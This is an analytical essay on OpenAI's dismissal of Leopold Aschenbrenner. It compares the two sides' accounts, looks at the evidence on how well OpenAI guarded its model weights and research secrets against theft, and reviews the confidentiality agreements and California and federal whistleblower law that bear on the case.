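In the other episode, an employee took aside Tasha McCauley, one of the directors who later removed Altman, and asked whether she knew about "the breach" in India. The employee meant Microsoft's release of an early version of ChatGPT there without a required safety review, not a theft. Altman had spent hours briefing the board without mentioning the breach. So Aschenbrenner was not the only employee to raise a problem directly with a director, though his written memo was much more conspicuous than a question at the end of a meeting.

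### The two accounts compared

Much of OpenAI's side is known only through Aschenbrenner's account. In the table, "agreed" means the company's known position is consistent with his, and "unaddressed" means the company has not commented publicly on the point.

| Step | Aschenbrenner | OpenAI | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| He raised concerns about security | Yes | Bourgeois said the company appreciated them | Agreed |
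| He took them to board members | Yes, in the security memo | Implied by the denial as Goldman relayed it | Apparently agreed |
| HR warned him for doing so | Yes | No public comment | Unaddressed |
| He sent the brainstorming document to three outsiders | Yes | By his account, this was the leak | Agreed |
| The document contained confidential information | No | Yes, by his account of its reply | Disputed |
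| A lawyer asked about his loyalty and his conduct during the board crisis | Yes | No public comment | Unaddressed |
| The HR warning turned a second warning into a dismissal | Yes, OpenAI told him so | No specific comment | Unaddressed |
| His security concerns led to the dismissal | Yes, through the memo and the warning | No | Disputed |

The last two rows are difficult because OpenAI has denied the general claim but has not commented on the specific mechanism Aschenbrenner describes.

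### Whether both can be true

A but-for cause is a factor without which the outcome would not have happened. The test is whether the outcome would change if the same events occurred without that factor.

By Aschenbrenner's account, he would have kept his job if either the leak finding or the earlier HR warning had been absent.

The same test can be applied to earlier events. Aschenbrenner wrote the security memo because he was worried about security, and HR warned him for sending it to board members. Without that worry, there would have been no memo, no warning and, on his account, no dismissal. In this sense, his concerns did lead to his separation, and OpenAI's statement is false.

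But the but-for test counts too many things as causes. OpenAI could not have fired Aschenbrenner without first hiring him, yet nobody would say that hiring him led to his dismissal. When people say that one thing led to another, they usually mean that the decision-maker treated the first as a reason for the second. OpenAI could therefore say that it had no objection to his concerns, that it warned him for going over his managers' heads, and that it later took the warning into account as it would any other. On that reading, Bourgeois's sentence is true, though lawyerly, and Aschenbrenner's account of how he came to be fired is also true.

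OpenAI can honestly distinguish Aschenbrenner's concerns from the way he circulated them if HR warned him for going to the board, whatever his memo said. That was the offence if HR would also have warned an employee who sent the same directors an equally blunt memo about office leases. It would also suggest this if HR would not have warned Aschenbrenner had his managers passed his memo to the directors themselves. He reported that the formal ground for the warning was that he had gone to the board, which supports OpenAI's distinction, but the HR employee's remarks about Chinese espionage were a reaction to what he wrote, which counts against it.

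Both sides could also be honest if the remark at the April meeting was wrong. Somebody may have told Aschenbrenner that the warning made the difference when OpenAI would have dismissed him anyway, for the leak together with the charge that he had been unforthcoming. He would then be reporting the remark accurately, and OpenAI would be right that his concerns did not affect the decision. The spokeswoman could just as easily have been the one who was mistaken, since she was presumably relying on what executives or lawyers told her.

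If none of this applies, the accounts conflict. If OpenAI means that the memo and the warning for it had no effect on the penalty, then either the company's statement is untrue or the explanation Aschenbrenner says he received was untrue.

Pavel Izmailov's case could help to show whether the HR warning contributed to Aschenbrenner's dismissal. OpenAI dismissed Izmailov in the same month, also for alleged leaking. If he had no earlier warning and had shared something equally minor, the company was firing people for a first offence, and Aschenbrenner's warning probably made no difference. If Izmailov's leak was much more serious, or he too had a warning on file, we can learn little from the comparison. The Information could not establish what he had allegedly leaked.

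## Evidence on how secure OpenAI was when he warned it

Aschenbrenner told Patel that he had considered OpenAI's security in 2023 "egregiously insufficient" to keep foreign actors from stealing its model weights and key algorithmic secrets. If he was right, HR warned him for giving the board an accurate report; otherwise, the executives who resented the memo had some reason to, since he had alarmed the board over very little.

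Aschenbrenner thought that a foreign government could have stolen secrets from OpenAI and that the company neglected basic security measures. These claims call for different evidence. Even well-defended organisations lose secrets to foreign intelligence services, so a company can be vulnerable to such theft without having neglected basic measures.

### What the memo probably argued

Only the memo's recipients have read it, so any account of its argument is a reconstruction. The best guides are *Lock Down the Labs*, the security chapter of *Situational Awareness*, and the passages on espionage in Aschenbrenner's interview with Patel. Both date from 2024, and in both he mostly discusses American AI companies in general. The memo presumably described specific weaknesses at OpenAI, which he could hardly have published.

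He thought that algorithmic secrets needed protection immediately, while stolen weights would matter mostly later. "Who cares if they steal the GPT-4 weights," he said to Patel. He feared the theft of a future model that could do AI research by itself. A government that copied such a model could use it to build better ones, and any American lead would vanish. But defending weights against a state would require new hardware and redesigned computing clusters, which take years to develop. A company that expected AGI in three or four years therefore had to start at once.

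Aschenbrenner estimated that better methods cut the computing power needed for a given result about threefold each year (half an order of magnitude), so two years of secret progress are worth a tenfold increase in computing power. He also estimated that American export controls on AI chips raised computing costs for Chinese companies perhaps threefold. On these figures, leaking a single year's methods would cancel the effect of the controls.

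*Situational Awareness* says that thousands of people across the AI companies had access to the most important secrets, with almost no background checks or limits on sharing information between teams. The companies kept material on outside software services that Aschenbrenner considered easy to hack. He also wrote that researchers talked about their work at San Francisco parties and that a spy could learn things by looking through the office windows. His best-documented example came from Google, which he thought probably had the best security in the industry. According to an indictment he cited, a man there copied code into Apple's Notes app, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them to his own account, which helped him avoid immediate detection.

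Aschenbrenner wanted the companies to start with the practices of secretive hedge funds, or with the protection Google gives to customer data. He thought this would help a great deal against ordinary industrial espionage. People at trading firms had told him that an hour's conversation could give away their whole advantage, yet the firms manage to keep it. He believed that resisting an all-out effort by Chinese intelligence would also require data centres cut off from outside networks and guarded like military bases, researchers with security clearances, and constant test attacks by the National Security Agency or a similar body, and that no company could do this without the government.

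He attributed the neglect to competition. A security measure that slows research by 10% may hurt a company that adopts it alone, but the country would gain if every company accepted the same delay.

Patel did not dispute that theft would be easy, but he doubted that it would matter so much. He suggested that a laboratory's advantage may lie in the intuition of a few researchers, which spies cannot copy, and that rivals often make the same discovery at about the same time. Aschenbrenner replied that China could work out the engineering, and that a lead of even six months or a year could be decisive once AI speeds up research. He also cited the physicist Enrico Fermi, who reluctantly kept secret his finding that graphite would work in a nuclear reactor. German physicists, misled by a faulty measurement of their own, chose heavy water, and their bomb project fell far behind.

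Some of this was almost certainly in the memo. Aschenbrenner said it dealt with weights and algorithmic secrets, and The Star reported that it named the Chinese government. It probably also complained about basic security measures, since he told Patel that he had raised security repeatedly and that OpenAI gave it low priority whenever such measures required a trade-off. The memo may not have called for a government project, since by his account, when OpenAI objected in April 2024 to his support for one, it cited a private message and some conversations with outsiders.

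Aschenbrenner offered no evidence that a government had stolen anything from OpenAI. The chapter quotes the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who wrote that China was downloading all American AI research every night but called this "my own assumption".

### The breach of early 2023

The only known theft from OpenAI is the early-2023 breach that two anonymous sources described in The Star. The hacker got into the internal messaging system and copied details from an employees' forum, but did not reach the systems that hold the models and so took no model weights.

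Executives told staff about the breach at a meeting in the San Francisco office in April 2023. They decided not to tell the public because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. They also did not tell the FBI or any other law enforcement agency. They thought the intruder was a private person and knew of no link to another country's government, so they saw no danger to national security.

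Checking whether customer data is missing is a sensible way to decide whether customers need to know, but it doesn't help in judging the loss of research secrets. The hacker had taken research secrets, and their loss was the subject of Aschenbrenner's memo. The executives may have been right that the hacker worked alone, but the two sources did not explain how the executives knew, and the FBI would have been better placed to check. Even a hacker working alone can later sell secrets to a government.

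The executives' belief that the hacker was a private individual was less reassuring than they seem to have thought. If one person could read OpenAI's technical discussions, a foreign intelligence service with far more people and money could surely have done the same. Their explanation therefore supports Aschenbrenner on algorithmic secrets. The breach is slightly more reassuring about model weights, because the hacker either failed to get from the messaging system to the models or never tried. The Star reported that the news made some employees fear theft by China and question how seriously the company took security.

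### Which incident sent him to the board

This breach may have been the "major security incident" that made Aschenbrenner take his memo to the board. The Times came close to saying so by placing the memo after the breach. A day later, *Security issues plague OpenAI as scrutiny increases* (Morris, 2024) said that the breach had "led" Aschenbrenner to send it.

Aschenbrenner described a different order of events. He said he wrote the memo, the incident happened a few weeks later, and he then went to the board. Transformer and thezvi both reported that order in June 2024, before the Times revealed the breach, so he did not rearrange his story in response to the news.

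The breach could be the incident only if he joined OpenAI, examined its security and wrote the memo within the first weeks of 2023. Yet in March of that year he was apparently still writing about the company from outside. He also told Patel that OpenAI fired him just before his vesting cliff. If he had joined by January or February 2023, the cliff must have come at least fourteen months after he started, rather than the usual year, though he never said how long the period was.

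The April staff meeting fits a little better, if Aschenbrenner was counting from the day he heard about the breach. But he would still have had to be at OpenAI by March to write the memo a few weeks earlier, and the cliff would still have been more than a year away when he started.

The remaining possibility is a separate incident later in 2023 that OpenAI has never made public. This fits everything Aschenbrenner said about the dates. It also fits the order of events in the Times, because a memo that reached the board in the summer or autumn came after the breach it reported. The newspaper would have been wrong only in thinking that he had alluded to that breach on the podcast.

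Two former employees, Saunders and Kokotajlo (2024), hinted at other problems in *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers on SB1047*, which refers to "a major security breach and a series of other internal security concerns". They gave no dates, and the concerns were not necessarily incidents.

The footnote in Patel's transcript withdraws a link about the incident without identifying the linked item. If Patel included the link when he released the interview on 4 June 2024, it cannot have pointed to a report of the early-2023 breach, because the Times did not break that story until 4 July. In that case the correction has no bearing on the breach. If he added the link after that date, it may well have pointed to the Times story, and the correction would then mean that Aschenbrenner had another event in mind.

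The dates make it unlikely, though not impossible, that the known breach prompted him to go to the board. They also make it unlikely that he wrote the memo before the breach, so he probably deserves no credit for predicting it. A second incident would mean OpenAI had two serious security failures in about a year, which would strengthen his case considerably, but nobody has publicly described one.

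### What other insiders said

The best evidence about the security of the model weights comes from William Saunders, who worked on OpenAI's technical staff for three years before resigning. In *Written Testimony of William Saunders*, Saunders (2024) told a US Senate subcommittee that for "long periods of time" OpenAI's systems had serious vulnerabilities that would have let him or hundreds of other engineers bypass access controls and take the company's best models, including GPT-4. He said OpenAI publicly claimed to take security seriously but did not prioritize it internally.

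Saunders did not date these periods or describe the vulnerabilities. His mention of GPT-4 suggests the periods fell between 2022, when OpenAI finished training that model, and May 2024, by which time he had left. Aschenbrenner's whole time at the company falls within that range, although OpenAI may have fixed the flaws before he arrived.

Saunders was describing what he and his fellow engineers could have done, so his account did not depend on Aschenbrenner's. He also had good reason to be careful, since knowingly lying to Congress is a crime. But he was not neutral. He had lost faith in the company, wrote about the superalignment team as "we", and was asking the senators for outside testing and legal protection for whistleblowers.

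Saunders and Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on policy at OpenAI, had written their letter a month earlier, in August 2024. It urged California's leaders to pass SB 1047, an AI safety bill that OpenAI opposed. They contrasted the breach with OpenAI's claim to have "strict internal security controls", and wrote that the company had fired a colleague "in part" for raising security concerns. They presumably meant Aschenbrenner, and "in part" matches the careful version of his claim. They did not explain how they knew, and may have heard it from him.

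Jan Leike, who had led the superalignment team with Sutskever, publicly criticised OpenAI when he resigned in May 2024. Saunders and Kokotajlo quoted his complaint that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He also wrote that OpenAI was "long overdue" in getting serious about the implications of AGI, and he listed security among the subjects that deserved much more of its effort. Leike was senior enough to know how the company set its priorities, and he agreed with Aschenbrenner about them. But he named no specific weakness and was mainly worried about preparing for later models, so his statement is weak evidence of how easily a thief could have got in during 2023.

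Matt Knight, OpenAI's head of security, gave the company's side to the Times in July 2024. He said OpenAI had begun investing in security years before ChatGPT and was "on a journey" to understand the risks, stay ahead of them and become more resilient. According to The Star, he also defended hiring the best people from anywhere, while admitting that this "comes with some risks, and we need to figure those out".

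Knight's account of OpenAI's security efforts does not contradict Saunders's account of the results, because a company can spend money on security for years and still leave a flaw that would let hundreds of employees take its best model. Knight spoke two months before Saunders testified, so he was not responding to him. In the remarks the Times printed, Knight did not claim that OpenAI could keep out a foreign intelligence service.

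### RAND's five security levels

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from the American research organisation RAND, provides a scale for comparing these claims. Sella Nevo and colleagues interviewed 32 experts, including eight senior security staff at leading AI companies. They identified 38 ways to steal weights, from guessing passwords to bribing employees and breaking in with weapons. They defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each defined by the strongest attackers that a system at that level could probably stop.

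| Level | Attackers the system can probably stop | OpenAI in 2023–24, on the public evidence |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Probably reached it |
| SL2 | Most professional hackers looking for an easy target | Uncertain |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and the company's own employees | Below it, if Saunders is right |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-backed groups and intelligence agencies | Below it |
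| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Below it |

RAND also listed the measures a company would need at each level, in addition to those for lower levels. SL1 includes access controls, access logs and logins that require more than a password. At SL2, the company keeps its weights only on servers, logs every sensitive use of them and has outsiders review its security. SL3 addresses untrustworthy staff by giving fewer people access to the weights and letting them use the weights only through software that makes copying difficult. At SL4, the company isolates the stored weights and uses hardware to limit how fast data can leave.

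The placements in the table are rough. RAND said its lists were guidance and not a complete standard. It published the final version in 2024, so OpenAI cannot be faulted for not following it in 2023.

The vulnerabilities that Saunders described are incompatible with SL3, because a system at that level should stop a disgruntled engineer. They do not prove that OpenAI was below SL2, because RAND left insiders out of that level and called them one of the biggest risks for a company that has reached it. However, an outsider who takes over an engineer's account also gets the engineer's access. If hundreds of accounts could lead to the weights, a professional hacker could have tried to trick any of hundreds of people.

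The early-2023 breach is harder to place on RAND's scale, which covers model weights, because the hacker took algorithmic secrets. RAND concentrated on weights partly because they are easier to protect than a model's design, which more employees need to know. RAND's later report, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, sets out five similar levels for such secrets.

If the executives were right about the 2023 hacker, the intruder was roughly the sort of attacker that a system at SL2 should stop most of the time, so one successful intrusion does not show that OpenAI was below that level. Moreover, the hacker got into a messaging system, which a company might reasonably guard less closely than its models. But OpenAI's employees were discussing valuable secrets on it, a habit that Aschenbrenner later criticised across the industry.

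### Could any developer have stopped a state?

Aschenbrenner was right that OpenAI could not have resisted a determined foreign government, but the same was probably true of every other AI developer, as he said himself. In *Situational Awareness* he pointed out that Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, had published a scale of security levels from 0 to 4 and placed itself at 0. By his reading, a developer would need level 3 to keep out North Korea and level 4 to have any chance against the most capable states. Given Google's rating, OpenAI, a much younger company, was unlikely to be near the top of the scale.

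Later estimates are similar. In *Security*, a talk put online by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker guessed that most leading developers were just finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, with perhaps a few starting on SL4. The speaker stressed that the companies do not publish this information. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, also put most of them at SL2 or SL3. These are informed guesses about a later period, when the companies had had more time to improve, so they suggest that OpenAI was no higher than SL3 in 2023 and quite possibly lower.

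Not all such estimates independently confirm Aschenbrenner's view. The 2025 post *Implications of the AI Security Gap*, for example, states that AI companies are a long way from being able to stop theft by a state, but it cites both him and RAND in support.

There was also no finished design that OpenAI could have bought and installed. Specialists did not publish the first version of a detailed standard for the highest security level, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, until 2026. RAND noted that even Google, Microsoft and several American intelligence agencies had suffered severe breaches after investing heavily in security. Lacking such defences in 2023 therefore did not by itself make OpenAI negligent.

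It is fairer to ask whether OpenAI should already have been working toward SL5. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* estimated that reaching that level could take five years of research and development, so a company that began in 2023 would have finished in about 2028. OpenAI had given its superalignment team until mid-2027 to learn how to control AI systems smarter than people, so its leaders thought such systems might arrive by around then. If they did, OpenAI had no time to spare. Aschenbrenner's warning was therefore reasonable, even though nobody could have acted on all of it that year and he did not think the theft of GPT-4 would have been a disaster.

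### Did OpenAI neglect basic measures?

This charge is more damaging, because OpenAI could have taken basic measures without waiting for new technology or government help, but there is less evidence for it. In the interview with Patel, Aschenbrenner did not name a measure that OpenAI had refused. In *Situational Awareness* he accused "most" leading American companies of rejecting basic measures if they had any cost. He also wrote that the companies could "barely" defend against "scriptkiddies", meaning amateurs who use other people's hacking tools. That claim is hard to reconcile with the 2023 breach, in which the hacker apparently got no further than the messaging system.

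Saunders provides the strongest support for Aschenbrenner's warning. He recalled that vulnerabilities that let engineers get past the access controls lasted for "long periods". The duration suggests neglect more than the flaws themselves do, since all complicated software has flaws. RAND lists basic access control under SL1 and continuous work on finding and fixing vulnerabilities under SL2, so a company could deal with this kind of problem without defences against spies.

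OpenAI neglected a basic duty, as Aschenbrenner said, if its security team knew of the flaws and managers would not spare the engineers to fix them. If the team discovered them late and then acted quickly, the company was careless or short-staffed. Saunders believed that low priority was the cause, but his testimony does not include the history of any particular flaw. There is no comparable testimony about OpenAI's competitors, so it is unclear whether the company was worse than they were.

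A smaller lapse came to light after Aschenbrenner had left. In July 2024 an engineer, Pedro José Pereira Vieito, noticed that the ChatGPT app for Mac stored users' conversations without encrypting them. According to Morris, a hacker could have read them with no effort, and OpenAI then released a version that encrypted them. The mistake was basic and involved customers' information, which the executives had treated as the important thing in 2023. But the app stored conversations on users' own computers, so a thief could not have used the flaw to reach OpenAI's weights or research.

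## Company rules and whistleblower law

Most employment in California is "at will", which means an employer can dismiss someone without giving a reason, as long as the real reason is not illegal. OpenAI therefore did not have to show that Aschenbrenner had broken a rule, but whether he broke one still affects how reasonable it was to punish him. The answer differs for his two disclosures, because he sent the security memo to OpenAI's directors and the brainstorming document to three people outside the company.

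### Could employees write to the board?

No rule from 2023 against writing to directors has become public. If there was one, it was probably in the employee handbook, which OpenAI has not published. Senator Warren and Representative Trahan (2024) asked Altman in August of that year for every version of the handbook used since January 2022.

Staff had few formal alternatives. OpenAI told senators that it introduced an anonymous reporting service, the Integrity Line, in March 2024, though OpenAI (2026) later gave the date as April. Both dates are months after the HR warning. In June 2024 the signatories of the Right to Warn letter were still asking AI companies for an anonymous way to reach their boards. Under a sensible rule, Aschenbrenner would have gone to the company's leaders first, which he says he did.

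The *Raising Concerns Policy* that OpenAI (2024) issued in October 2024 is the earliest published guide to what the company considered proper. OpenAI told employees they could raise concerns in whatever way was "most comfortable" to them, such as through a manager, HR, the legal team or the Integrity Line. It did not list or forbid writing to a director, and it promised not to retaliate against anyone who raised a concern in good faith, even if it proved unfounded. A formal warning for sending directors a memo would be hard to reconcile with that promise.

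The same policy was nevertheless poorly suited to the memo. Its examples of security concerns were leaks and misuse of the company's systems, which are wrongdoing by individuals. Complaints about the company's priorities went to the teams in charge of the subject, and only certain reports of misconduct went to the board's audit committee. A memo arguing that OpenAI gave security too low a priority would probably have gone to the people it criticised.

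A much longer version from OpenAI (2026), dated 12 January, added a category for AI safety concerns, covering any risk of harm from OpenAI's technology to customers, third parties or society. The compliance team can pass such concerns to the board's Safety and Security Committee. The definition is broad enough to include the theft of model weights, although OpenAI did not give theft as an example.

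But the revised policy defines retaliation as punishment for using one's rights "under this policy", and excludes "honest feedback or performance management". If an employee wrote straight to a director today, OpenAI could argue that he had not used one of its channels, or that a warning from HR was performance management. The AI Whistleblower Initiative, a non-profit that advises people inside AI companies, noted in *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) that employees who disagree with the outcome of a report have no stated way to take it to the committee themselves.

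AIWI also warned that such policies seldom give employees rights they can enforce in court. It cited research finding that people who reported internally account for over 90% of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws. This is partly because many people go to their employer first, but reporting internally still doesn't guarantee protection from retaliation.

### Could he share the brainstorming document?

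New OpenAI employees signed a confidentiality agreement, which the company has not published. But its *General Release* for departing staff (OpenAI, 2024) referred to that agreement and described what the company regarded as proprietary, including not only trade secrets and computer programs but also forecasts, strategies, policies, staffing and "philosophies". Employees could not disclose any of this without written consent from the chief operating officer.

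If the agreement Aschenbrenner signed was equally broad, he probably broke it. The disputed line about planning for AGI by 2027–2028 looks like a forecast or a strategy, and he has never said he had written consent. His best defence is that the rule covered only information "of a confidential or secret nature", and that the date, at least, was already public.

However, a rule that covers a company's philosophies covers almost any conversation about work. If OpenAI's researchers shared drafts with outsiders as often as Aschenbrenner says, many of them must have broken the rule too, and the company let them. His breach would then give OpenAI a ground for dismissing him, but it would not explain why the company chose him. An at-will employer may enforce its rules selectively, as long as its reason for choosing whom to punish is legal. So even if the leak charge was accurate, it matters whether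 the law protected the security memo.

OpenAI was more explicit in the 2026 policy, which listed "unauthorized disclosure to third parties" as misconduct. In the accompanying announcement, OpenAI distinguished raising concerns from revealing trade secrets, which it still prohibited because of the technology's implications for national security. Aschenbrenner had given much the same reason for wanting those secrets better protected.

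### The exit agreement he refused

OpenAI had a further means of keeping former employees quiet. The exit papers from OpenAI are a form for someone who had resigned, so those it offered Aschenbrenner may have differed. Under the form, employees who wanted to keep shares that had already vested had to sign a release within 60 days. The release itself lapsed unless they signed within seven. By signing, they agreed:

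- not to make disparaging statements to any third party in a way likely to harm OpenAI's reputation, with no end date
- to keep the terms of the agreement secret for good
- to give up legal claims against the company, including claims for wrongful termination, retaliation and whistleblowing
- to let OpenAI recover the shares, plus its legal fees, if they broke the agreement

Daniel Kokotajlo, who resigned in April 2024, refused to sign even though he believed he would lose his vested shares. OpenAI dismissed Aschenbrenner just before his vesting cliff, so he had no vested shares to lose. He told Patel that the company still offered him equity worth close to a million dollars if he signed, and that he turned it down because "freedom is priceless".

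Aschenbrenner was fairly mild about the offer. He called it "pretty rough" to make people sign to keep shares they had already earned, but said that a severance agreement might be different. The distinction is sound, because companies often pay dismissed employees to give up their claims, whereas OpenAI was threatening to take away pay that other departing employees already had.

Thezvi suspected that OpenAI had fired Aschenbrenner before his vesting cliff to gain leverage over him. The timing is weak evidence of such a plan, because the standard papers also gave the company leverage through vested shares, so it would have lost little by waiting a few weeks.

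If Aschenbrenner had signed papers like these, he would have given up any claim for retaliation, and he probably could not have given the interview that most knowledge of the case comes from. The papers may also explain why nobody else spoke up in April and early May 2024, since former colleagues who had signed them risked losing their shares if they criticised the company. Their silence in those weeks therefore does not count against his account. Their later silence is harder to explain this way, although they still had to protect confidential information.

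In May 2024, after the news site Vox published the terms, OpenAI said it would remove the non-disparagement clauses and release former employees from them, except where the promise was mutual, Quartz reported. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quoted Altman's apology, in which he said that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he "did not know this was happening". According to Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent*, further documents leaked to Vox suggested that he did know, because he and other executives had signed papers containing such terms.

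### The complaint to the regulator and the senators' letters

On 1 July 2024 one or more anonymous whistleblowers wrote to the chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets and forbids companies to obstruct people who want to report to it. Their lawyers summarised the letter in Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto's *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024). The whistleblowers alleged that OpenAI's agreements:

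- banned disparagement without exempting reports to the SEC
- required the company's consent before anyone gave confidential information to federal authorities
- made employees keep agreements secret even when the agreements themselves broke securities law
- made employees give up the rewards that Congress had created for whistleblowers

They asked the SEC to fine OpenAI for every improper agreement and to make it tell all past and current staff about their rights.

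The *General Release* partly supports them. It required employees to give up any money they might receive from a government agency's case, and its confidentiality clause contained no exception for reports to the authorities. Another clause gives OpenAI a partial defence because it allowed employees to give information to any state or federal agency, though a worried employee might not have found or trusted that clause.

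Five senators wrote about OpenAI's security before Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, wrote about the agreements. In their letter of 22 July (Office of Senator Brian Schatz, 2024), they cited the Times report on the 2023 breach and asked whether employees had raised concerns about the company's cybersecurity. Bourgeois had already acknowledged that Aschenbrenner had done so. The senators also asked how OpenAI would stop foreign adversaries from stealing its models or research.

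Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, whose name appears on the exit letter as general counsel, replied on 31 July. According to a news agency report that NDTV carried, he told the senators that employees had ways to raise safety concerns and that OpenAI would not enforce non-disparagement agreements unless they were mutual. The report did not mention any answer about earlier cybersecurity warnings.

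Grassley (2024) wrote the next day to ask for the revised agreements and the number of employees who had sought permission since 2023 to give information to federal authorities. His staff had already requested documents about the agreements, but OpenAI had not yet supplied them, according to Press Herald's *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove it's not silencing staff* (2024). Bourgeois responded that the company's whistleblower policy protected the right to raise issues with any government agency.

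A week later Warren and Trahan asked which document governed if the handbook conflicted with an employment agreement. The answer mattered because a promise in the handbook not to retaliate protects employees much less if a signed confidentiality agreement overrides it. They also asked whether OpenAI had disciplined anyone who used the Integrity Line. Neither Grassley nor the five senators named Aschenbrenner or asked why the company had dismissed him.

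### California law in 2024

California's general whistleblower statute, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, forbids employers to retaliate against employees who report suspected lawbreaking. Employees can report to a government agency, to a person with authority over them, or to a colleague with the power to investigate or correct the problem. The statute protects them even if they are mistaken, as long as they have reasonable cause to believe that the information reveals a violation of a law or regulation.

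Aschenbrenner probably chose an acceptable recipient for the security memo. Until the November 2023 board crisis, two of OpenAI's directors were also his bosses. A court might have had to decide whether an outside director had "authority over" a junior employee, but it would be odd if the law protected a complaint to a manager but not one to the manager's supervisors.

The main difficulty in applying whistleblower law was the memo's subject, because weak security is not necessarily illegal. California requires businesses to take reasonable care of customers' personal information, but Aschenbrenner wrote about OpenAI's own model weights and algorithmic secrets. In 2023 no general law required an AI company to protect its inventions from foreign spies. OpenAI had made security promises to the White House that July, but they were voluntary.

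The memo might have revealed a legal violation if, for example, OpenAI had misled investors or customers about its security. But Aschenbrenner told Patel only that the security was inadequate, not that he thought it broke the law. The Right to Warn letter, which thezvi reproduced, argued that ordinary whistleblower protections were inadequate because they focus on illegal activity, while many of the risks from AI were not yet regulated.

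If Aschenbrenner had been able to show suspected illegality, he could have proved much more easily why OpenAI fired him. Under California law, an employee need only show that the protected report contributed to the dismissal. The employer must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed him anyway for legitimate reasons. By Aschenbrenner's account, OpenAI had told him that it would not have. The company's public denial would not have been enough to meet that burden in court.

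Federal securities law would not have helped either. AIWI noted that under the Supreme Court's ruling in *Digital Realty*, the Dodd-Frank Act's ban on retaliation does not protect people who report only inside their company. Aschenbrenner has never said he went to the SEC.

The brainstorming document is a simpler case, because Aschenbrenner sent it to private individuals. When OpenAI dismissed three other researchers in 2026, Charlie Bullock, a policy director at the legal research group LawAI, wrote in a post that Nolan quoted that California protects whistleblowers who go to the government or report internally, but not those who disclose information to private third parties or the press. He knew of no law that protected disclosures to outside AI safety organisations, and thought there probably should not be one. He added that this did not make the dismissals right.

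Aschenbrenner has not claimed that he was blowing the whistle when he shared the document. He has said that sharing drafts was customary at OpenAI, but that is an argument about fairness and would not have given him whistleblower protection.

### The same facts under newer laws

California has since passed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026. Grassley introduced an AI Whistleblower Protection Act in Congress in May 2025, but it had not become law by late January 2026, according to AIWI.

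| | General California statute | SB 53 | Federal bill, as introduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who it covers | Employees generally | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | Employees and contractors |
| What they must reasonably believe they are reporting | A violation of a law or regulation | A specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53 | A security lapse that could let someone steal AI technology, among other things |
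| Protected recipients | Government, or people in the company with authority over the employee or power to investigate | The state attorney general, federal authorities, or similar people in the company | Government, Congress, or similar people in the company |

SB 53 might not have applied to OpenAI in 2023. It covers developers that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, and outside estimates put GPT-4 at about a fifth of that. A more useful hypothetical is a researcher in Aschenbrenner's position sending the same memo today.

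That researcher might count as a covered employee. The superalignment team worked on keeping control of very capable AI, and some losses of control are critical safety incidents under the law. But protecting the company from spies was not part of the team's job. AIWI noted that OpenAI does not limit which employees may use its anonymous channel for SB 53 concerns, and took this as a sign that the company treats all its employees as covered.

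The required danger would be harder to show. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must also play a specific part in that incident, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. The law refers to how a company stores its models, so poorly guarded weights could qualify. But Aschenbrenner mainly feared that China would gain a military advantage, and he did not think the theft of GPT-4 would matter much. The theft of algorithmic secrets would fit the definition even less well than the theft of weights.

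The researcher would be better protected by reporting a violation of SB 53 itself. The law requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework that covers how they protect unreleased model weights from theft. If the memo showed that OpenAI was not taking the measures it had published, the researcher would be reporting a violation of state law, and the general statute could apply too. A researcher whose memo argued only that the published measures were too weak would still have trouble qualifying for protection.

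SB 53 also requires companies to tell their officers and directors about internal whistleblowing reports every quarter. AIWI found no commitment to do this in OpenAI's 2026 policy, though the company may do it in practice. If it does, a report like Aschenbrenner's, made today through the anonymous channel, should reach the directors without the employee having to write to them.

The federal bill would fit his memo much better, because it defines a security vulnerability to include lapses that could let a foreign entity obtain AI technology. He would not have to show that weak security was illegal or that a catastrophe was likely. Neither SB 53 nor the bill would protect him for sending the brainstorming document to private researchers.

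### Nationality law and the remark about racism

Discrimination law may explain some of the discomfort behind the HR employee's reported remark that worrying about Chinese espionage was racist. Besides limiting hiring, as The Star mentioned, the law restricts how a company treats its employees, so OpenAI could not deny staff access to its secrets because they were of Chinese origin. There are exceptions, for example where a regulation or government contract requires citizenship, but a private company cannot create one just because it fears spies.

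OpenAI could still do a lot to guard against espionage without singling anyone out. It could run the same background checks on everyone in a sensitive job. RAND's measures against untrustworthy staff also protect against a disgruntled American as well as a foreign agent.

No one who has publicly described the security memo has mentioned a proposal for extra scrutiny of Chinese colleagues. If the memo did contain one, HR had good reason to object, because anyone who later sued OpenAI for discrimination could have used it as evidence, especially if the company had acted on it. But HR could have told Aschenbrenner that this proposal was unlawful and let the directors consider the rest of the memo.

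The law limits what an employer may do to its staff because of their origins. It does not stop anyone from warning that a foreign government might steal from the company, so it does not explain the remark as Aschenbrenner reported it.

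## What OpenAI did about security before and after

Aschenbrenner told Patel that when he raised security at OpenAI, the leaders would call it "our number one priority". But when a basic measure required serious resources or a trade-off, he said, they "invariably" put other priorities first. He compared this with the company's unkept promise to commit 20% of its computing power to superalignment.

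Matt Knight, OpenAI's head of security, said in The Star that the company began investing in security "years before ChatGPT", but he did not say how much it had invested or what it had given up, so his statement does not establish how serious the investment was. A security budget or staff count for 2022 to 2024 would show this, but OpenAI does not appear to have published either.

### Security work in 2022–24

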